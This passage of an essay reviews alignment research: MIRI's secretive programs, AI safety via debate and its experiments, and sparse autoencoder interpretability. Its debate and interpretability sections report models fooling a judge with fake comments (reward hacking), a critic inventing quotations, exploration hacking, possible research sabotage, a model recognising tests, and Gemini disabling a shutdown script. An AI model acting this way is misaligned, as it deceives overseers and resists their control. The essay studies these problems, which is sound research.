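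In the same November 2018 post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". One reason was that a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and so makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, with probability theory, which became central to machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own insights would resemble. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from research.

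He acknowledged that MIRI would get less scientific feedback and that donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that in two years it would probably want a case that was easier to evaluate, but in 2018 MIRI made it impossible for the public to evaluate most of its new work.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI anyway. In February 2019 it awarded a further $2,652,500 over two years and described the basic pros and cons as similar to before. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists another $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and puts MIRI's spending that year at slightly over $7.4 million.

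### MIRI's verdicts on its own work

In the 2018 post, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research "to die soon". At the end of 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. On December 21, 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

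Soares also thought the work was moving too slowly for the time available, so MIRI would do better to try something else. On that view, the program was failing even if the theory was right, and that judgment depended on his estimate of when dangerous AI would arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research.

This verdict did not cover agent foundations. The same update presented new results in that area, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. It also highlighted infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses.

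MIRI gave up on agent foundations more than three years later, mainly because it thought too little time was left. In 2024 Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and he had more hope than before that governments would agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected. In a fall 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years.

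The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that the team's work would produce significant results soon enough. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the leadership considered alternatives but decided that "parting ways made the most sense".

One reader of the newsletter objected that a halt is meant to gain time for something. If MIRI's campaign succeeded, the deadline that counted against agent foundations would be pushed later. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to smarter people. The reader had anticipated this and argued that those people would want as much earlier work as possible to build on. This seems a good argument for keeping a small team, because its work would be most valuable if MIRI's main plan succeeded.

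Agent foundations research lost its original home at MIRI but is still active elsewhere in 2026. In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding. He and Garrabrant are now on a new team at an organization called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes the team's work as continuing in the spirit of MIRI's and says it will recruit more researchers.

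### Why the programs stalled

The problem may simply be very hard. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one participant doubted that even 100 years of work would solve the open technical problems, partly because of how little agent foundations had achieved in about ten. But ten years of work by a small group is a short record. In origin-of-life research, almost fifty years passed between Oró's synthesis of adenine and Sutherland's synthesis of two nucleotides. If progress is slow because the problem is hard, researchers who try other methods on the same questions should get stuck too.

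Alternatively, MIRI may have chosen the wrong approach, as Open Philanthropy's advisors suspected. Its researchers could have gone on solving well-defined problems that had less and less to do with real AI systems, much as Carnap's inquiry ended with problems about colored balls in an urn. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a relevant experiment. Researchers would choose a limited subject, use only simple and fast traders, approximate the prices with standard methods, and see whether the resulting program learned logical patterns well. Success would suggest the theory can guide practice, as Shannon's did in chess. One failure would mean little, but repeated failures in different subjects would count against the approach.

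Lack of resources is a weak explanation for the limited progress of the 2017 directions. MIRI's spending almost quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, and Soares had expected that program to make good use of more staff. Hiring was slower than the spending suggests, though. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports only three additional research staff since the 2017 fundraiser. A shortage of people is a more plausible explanation for agent foundations, which needed unusual mathematicians, and money alone might not have fixed that shortage.

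Language models may also have overtaken the work. This explains the end of agent foundations at MIRI fairly well, but less so the end of the 2017 directions, which Soares gave up on almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The advisors' 2016 warning about deep learning, which did not depend on how impressive the papers were, now looks like the most useful part of the review. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That shows influence, but stronger evidence would be developers using one of those ideas to make a language model safer.

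Outsiders can at least read the agent foundations papers and try such tests, but they cannot do this for the 2017 directions. When Soares listed three possible causes of failure, nobody outside MIRI had the technical details to choose between them. Other researchers could not learn which ideas to avoid, or notice that an idea was missing only one piece. Sutherland's group could use reactions from 1970 and 1971 because the chemists who discovered them had published them, even though the reactions had not led to a convincing synthesis at the time.

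Secrecy also left donors relying on MIRI's own reports. MIRI was candid about the failure in 2020, but its optimism in 2018 had been a poor predictor of the outcome. Publishing the research would not have fully solved this problem, since reviewers in 2016 had four papers to read and still struggled to judge the program.

However, a funder can check a secret program even if it publishes nothing. Dewey and Christiano had reviewed logical induction in confidence, and a trusted reviewer could do the same for other unpublished work. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress. If he had given a trusted reviewer a dated list of these achievements, the reviewer could have told donors how many MIRI had reached by 2020 without revealing what they were.

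## Supervising AI by debate, 2018 to 2026

MIRI wanted a theory of safe agents before anyone built them. Other researchers accepted that developers would keep training AI systems with rewards, and tried to make the rewards more accurate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed having a second AI system attack the first one's answer to help a human judge it.

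In the basic game, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which system gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems by having them play it many times. After training, developers can use the systems' answers without running the debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The human judge can't compare every destination in the world, but can probably judge the claim about expedited service. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a dishonest debater will usually lose, and training will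 favor honesty. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

They supported the hope with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A program that can only do quick checks can confirm an answer if somebody supplies a short proof. If the same program judges a debate between two perfect players, it can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation would take. This much larger class of problems is called PSPACE.

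Suppose, for example, that the question is how many primes there are below some 100-digit number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 330 rounds the range has shrunk to a single number, so the judge has to do only simple arithmetic and one easy test of whether that number is prime.

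No real debater could play like this, because to know which half contains the mistake, the opponent must know how many primes are in that half, and counting them would take far too long. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never play badly. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect practical systems to achieve as much.

The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This was encouraging, but debaters can mislead a judge with sentences in ways they can't with pixels.

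### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debaters' help.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. When debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had not seen the rest of the debate. But they could not find a rule to stop debaters from giving a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate.

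Suppose two debaters are given a huge number that is the product of two primes. Both know from a quick test that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them would take more computing than either debater has. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false, but can only guess which. If it guesses wrong, it has challenged a true claim and loses. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again. The chance that the honest debater guesses right six times in a row is one in a million.

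Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. Nothing in the physics arguments would alert a judge in this way. A debater can also construct such arguments by a general method. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a related statement A that neither side can settle, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 statements, only one of which is false.

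One debater tells the judge that the argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is correct. Checking a few steps would usually turn up nothing wrong in either a flawed argument or a correct one. Two of the honest physics arguments already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win.

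Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The new finding from the experiments was that people could construct such arguments in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question in the study.

### Why the negative result was useful

The 2018 theorem assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find any flaw in an argument. The experiments showed that this assumption had failed, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify in full.

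Researchers also learned from this what a repair would have to do. It could restrict debate to arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes. It could use arguments so robust that they fail only if they contain many mistakes, since a random check would then probably find one. Or it could give up on verifying some knowledge by debate and look for another way to trust what a system has learned from data. If someone later claimed to have fixed debate, researchers could ask which of these the new method did. Other researchers got no such guidance from the failure of MIRI's 2017 directions.

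### Writing the whole argument out

In the first repair, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replaced the step-by-step splitting of claims. One debater writes out its full reasoning, and the other can point to a faulty step. They proved that the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the reasoning is. For instance, a human checking a long legal contract might read only a few sentences.

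The drawback is that somebody has to write out all the reasoning in a form a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer by a short route humans cannot follow, while the version they can follow is too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that writing everything out would avoid the problem but have this drawback. The 2023 theorem made their fallback rigorous while requiring little human time, but it did not achieve the original aim of the 2018 proposal.

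### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims but gave the debaters different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The *estimator* no longer has to find a flaw, and only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate then proceeds in rounds:

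1. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
2. The prover divides that subclaim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for these.
3. If the new probabilities imply that the old one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses. If they imply the opposite, the prover loses.
4. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

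In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The argument needs all ten to be true, so by this estimate it has no chance of being right. The prover must then show that one of the probabilities is wrong, but it doesn't know which range contains the factor either. If it picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, it will gain 10 points nine times out of ten and lose 90 points the other time, which averages to zero. The honest side therefore wins even when nobody can find the flaw, which would have made it lose under the old rules.

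The main theorem extends this to obfuscated arguments of any kind. For every prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover and produces probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. A lying prover therefore earns less than an honest one could.

An honest prover also needs protection, because an estimator could reject a good argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The guarantee that honesty pays holds under two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and the argument must be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The argument is stable if

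chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims that all have to be true, ρ is 10, and a 10% doubt about each can be enough to sink it. This is close to the robustness that Barnes and Christiano had asked for five years earlier.

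Stability also affects how much training is needed. For an argument five levels deep, developers need on the order of ρ⁵ debates to get a useful signal, which is about 1,000 if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but a protocol that rejected most true answers would be useless.

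The theorem has other limits. It proves that a good estimator exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing one cannot be run because it needs the true answers. The bound on the estimator's compute also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in the bound is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The abstract also makes a weaker claim than the title, that the protocol mitigates obfuscation rather than avoids it.

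The version dated July 2026 adds that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. A funder who had counted the theorem as finished in 2025 would have been a little early, though the fix kept the basic idea.

The debate work resembles the nucleotide problem, where Sutherland's group stopped trying to join ribose to a base and made a nucleotide by forming the bond before either existed. But the debate researchers have only a proof about idealized debaters.

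### Language models as debaters in 2024

Other researchers were testing simpler debates with language models. Their models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the results are now only of historical interest, but the designs still matter.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters argued for opposite ones over three rounds. A tool confirmed whether their quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks it questions.

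| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, as the 2018 proposal would predict. However, debaters who can quote from a story are obviously useful to a judge who cannot see it, and judging an AI system that reasons better than the judge is a different problem.

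Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The researchers also acknowledged that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

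The theory predicts honesty only from debaters trained by playing the game, and neither experiment trained them that way. A funder could still have read the results as a sign that debate worked only when the debaters had information to pass on.

### Training with debate in 2026

Google DeepMind ran that experiment two years later. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which did not change during training, acted as the judge and supplied the rewards. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the solution and was rewarded whenever the judge rejected it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

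Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap, or about two percentage points. That accuracy did not fall later is more important than those two points, because on tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

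The critic's behavior is less reassuring. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then it used a lot of bold type and capital letters, and against a weakened judge it often invented quotations. In their post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They don't mind if the critic lies, because developers will keep only the solutions. But they concede that limiting the critic may also prevent it from explaining a subtle mistake.

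Another of the team's tests bears more directly on the hope of 2018. It found that being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones was evidently not enough for the critic to convince this judge. The researchers used correct answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

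Much may therefore depend on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges improved, but the results for models were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. The mixed results are awkward for developers, who need AI judges because humans are too slow to judge every debate in training.

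*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 work comparing four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

None of these experiments used the prover–estimator protocol. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* describes the first full test of it with trained language models, on long texts with checkable answers. Carefully matching the rewards to the theory did not prevent failures. The results of this one test might reflect the models or the training more than the protocol, but the strongest theory and the most encouraging experiment still concern different protocols.

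### What a developer would have to show

The UK AI Security Institute had already worked out how the theory and experiments might fit together. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI company that uses an agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage the results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. The company would have to defend four claims:

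1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that sabotaging a study takes 20 bad actions and the agent takes 500 actions in a session. An error rate of 1% gives about five errors, too few for sabotage even if all are deliberate. A rate of 5% gives about 25, which is enough, so the argument fails. It also fails wherever a single bad action could do great harm, so Buhl and colleagues restrict the sketch to settings where individual mistakes do little harm.

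The first claim has the largest gap. An agent might avoid certain moves during training, such as giving a good counterargument, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and Buhl and colleagues knew of no reliable way to rule it out. The second claim depended on the prover–estimator theorem, which was not yet published. Even with the corrected theorem, nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments, or that human judges lack shared biases a debater could exploit.

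Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with 2025 techniques. The 2026 mathematics experiment strengthens the case that debate can make rewards harder to cheat, but it tested only final answers that a computer can check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to try tasks without clear answers next, and suggest measuring success with a more powerful judge that is not used in training.

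## Sparse autoencoders, a method tested against simpler ones

A judge in a debate sees only what the AI systems write. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal states. If they succeed, a developer could learn, for example, that a model has recognized a safety test as a test, even if the model never writes this down. From 2023 to early 2025, many interpretability researchers worked on one method, the sparse autoencoder.

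### Why researchers turned away from single neurons

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and its layers change these numbers in turn until they determine the next word. Much of this computation happens in *neurons*, units that each take in many numbers and produce one. Researchers can record every neuron in a model, switch any of them off and try any input. This should make a model much easier to study than a brain, but they still have to find out what the numbers mean.

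The simplest hope, that each neuron stood for one concept, faded because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in a well-known image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

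The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons allow only three pairs, but 100 neurons allow 4,950. This scheme works only if few concepts are present at once, because "cat" and "chair" together make all three neurons fire, and so do "cat" and "bread".

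### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the concepts from the mixture. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard approach as a sum:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Each d is a *direction*, a list of numbers as long as x, and is supposed to correspond to one concept. Each z measures how strongly that concept is present and is usually zero. A direction together with its z is called a *latent*. An autoencoder has many more latents than x has numbers. For one small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents to describe activations of 2,304 numbers.

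The autoencoder is itself a small neural network, which takes in x and works out the z values. Researchers train it on millions of activations to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the latents and multiplies the sum by λ, so each latent the autoencoder uses increases the loss. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can use thousands of latents at once, and the result would be too complicated for anyone to understand. If λ is very large, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder uses no latents and reconstructs nothing. Some newer designs drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of latents at once, such as 20.

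The method needs no labeled examples, so it might find concepts nobody had thought to look for. But nothing in the formula rewards latents for matching the concepts a model uses or for being understandable. Researchers hoped both would follow from accurate reconstruction with few latents.

Early results seemed to justify the hope. In 2023 two groups trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among the most capable models. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field. Some researchers wanted an accurate list of everything a model represents, which developers could search for signs of danger. They competed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer latents, and progress on this was easy to measure.

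### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, reported a different kind of test. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the latents against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders made anything possible that simpler methods did not. They reasoned that the method should already do this if it was eventually going to help with ambitious safety work.

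Their task was to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. The training prompts came from one public collection of harmful requests and another of harmless ones. The team disguised some of the harmful prompts with *jailbreaks*, text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character. They also turned harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 more from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

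The simple method was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers find the weights from labeled examples, which is quick and takes little compute. The sparse autoencoder's version used the same examples but only the strengths of a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the latents might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

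They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. With between 5 and 20 latents, the sparse probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

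If the team had tested only the latents, they could have truthfully reported that a few readable concepts detect harmful prompts almost perfectly. That report might have persuaded a funder to pay for more autoencoders, even though a much simpler method detected those prompts better.

In a second experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This made almost no difference on familiar prompts but lowered the score by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that the probe needed.

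The latents did help with one thing, finding problems in the data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing them. They fixed this and similar problems before the main test, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. However, other researchers had found such problems by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

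Smith and colleagues decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". They based this partly on one experiment, which they called disheartening but not enough by itself. Other groups had also reported poor results when they used the method to detect other properties, remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior, and most of the successes were in niche or contrived settings. The team suspected that the field had overinvested in the method, but still thought work on its specific flaws was worthwhile, because it is very hard to tell which flaws are fixable.

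### What the test could show about autoencoders

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the best reply. Even if a sparse autoencoder split every activation into understandable concepts with nothing missing, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might do no better than a linear probe. Harmful intent may depend on many subtle cues, as Smith and colleagues suggested, and a linear probe can use all of them. In Marks's view, Smith and colleagues had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. The negative result was useful, but it was not a finding about sparse autoencoders.

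The DeepMind team partly agreed. They wrote that in hindsight they were much more confused about whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won. But they still counted the result against the method because detecting harmful intent is an important task and, whatever the reason, the latents were not much use for it.

Marks is probably right about the main comparison, but the objection does not apply to the second experiment. In that experiment, the probe could use every number in the reconstruction, so a limit on the number of concepts cannot explain its lower score. The lower score is direct evidence of a flaw in these autoencoders.

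Marks's reply also raises a problem for other interpretability researchers, because if a method that requires no understanding of the model does a job better, that is a reason to think interpretability in general is less necessary for the job. Marks accepted this, and proposed that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. In an earlier experiment by Marks and others, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. The researchers identified the latents related to gender and removed them, without needing labeled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists, but is less confident that it will.

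### Sanity checks against known features and random directions

In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders more directly, on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built the data to fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They also set the autoencoders to the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time, though nobody knows either number for a real model.

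When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs reconstructed about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true features (one design found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which strictly limits the number of latents for each activation, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs then reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the true features and the other three found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a dangerous intention might be rare.

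An autoencoder can reconstruct data well with the wrong features because it has 3,200 directions to combine in a space of only 100 dimensions. Even if none of them matches a true feature, some set of 20 will usually add up to something fairly close to a given activation. Researchers who competed on reconstruction could therefore have improved their scores for years without getting closer to the true features.

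Korznikov and colleagues then compared normal autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values, this time on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. If the usual measures can detect meaningful features, the normal autoencoders should have scored much better.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well an AI system could describe the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
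| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise changes to a model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The autoencoders were only partly random, because they still learned everything that the researchers had not fixed. In the version that matched normal training on the second measure, each direction could also turn up to 37 degrees away from its random starting point. That is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, on a scale where 1 means identical. A turn of 37 degrees can raise a direction's similarity to any chosen target to about 0.6. The results show that high scores on these measures are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real concepts, but they do not prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing meaningful.

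TopK's results suggest that some of the problems come from particular designs and may be fixable. But even the best design missed more than half of the features in the realistic version, even though the data was made to suit the method.

### Uses for discovery

Sparse autoencoders have done better at suggesting what to investigate. In an auditing exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal used latents to help find it. This came closer to the original purpose than classifying prompts, since the teams had no labeled examples of the goal. But Marks, who worked on the exercise, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program were still developing new versions of the method and called it "a valuable tool" in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

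A newer method has the same aim but uses ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those with the alternatives.

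This is about as close as anyone has come to the use that interpretability researchers intended. But the training again rewards only reconstruction, so a description could sound plausible and be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew this and confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team went further than it had in March and gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on tasks it could test with current models. It would try the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model.

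Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They needed only one direction for one known concept, and sparse autoencoders did not find a better one.

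In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations. The model was confused because it had been told both to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

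The team also criticized its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few latents. In hindsight, nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be, or what a small improvement would make possible. The team now recommends that researchers exploring out of curiosity set a time limit, such as two weeks, and then try to show that their findings help with a testable task.

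One commenter on the announcement objected that this way of thinking steers people away from the most important science. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and might have worked on something else if they had considered only projects likely to produce benefits within ten years. The team had already responded to a similar objection in the announcement. It granted that the objection might be right and that part of the field should do open-ended research, but it thought that too many interpretability researchers already preferred such work and that the hard part is knowing which ideas are worth persisting with.

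The objection is strong against anyone who asks for a practical use in advance, but weaker against someone who only asks for a test. Newton could not have named the eventual uses of his theory, but he could show quite early that it explained the motions of the planets. The DeepMind team accepts tests of this kind, in which researchers use their explanation of a model to predict something they have not yet observed. Two weeks seems very short for a new theory, although the team allows extensions and longer limits where experiments are slow.

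Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers increasingly need methods that look inside. The deadline has therefore made reading internal states more urgent and a slow route to it harder to justify.

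### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve the problem that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In 2026, several groups found that this problem was much smaller than most researchers had believed.

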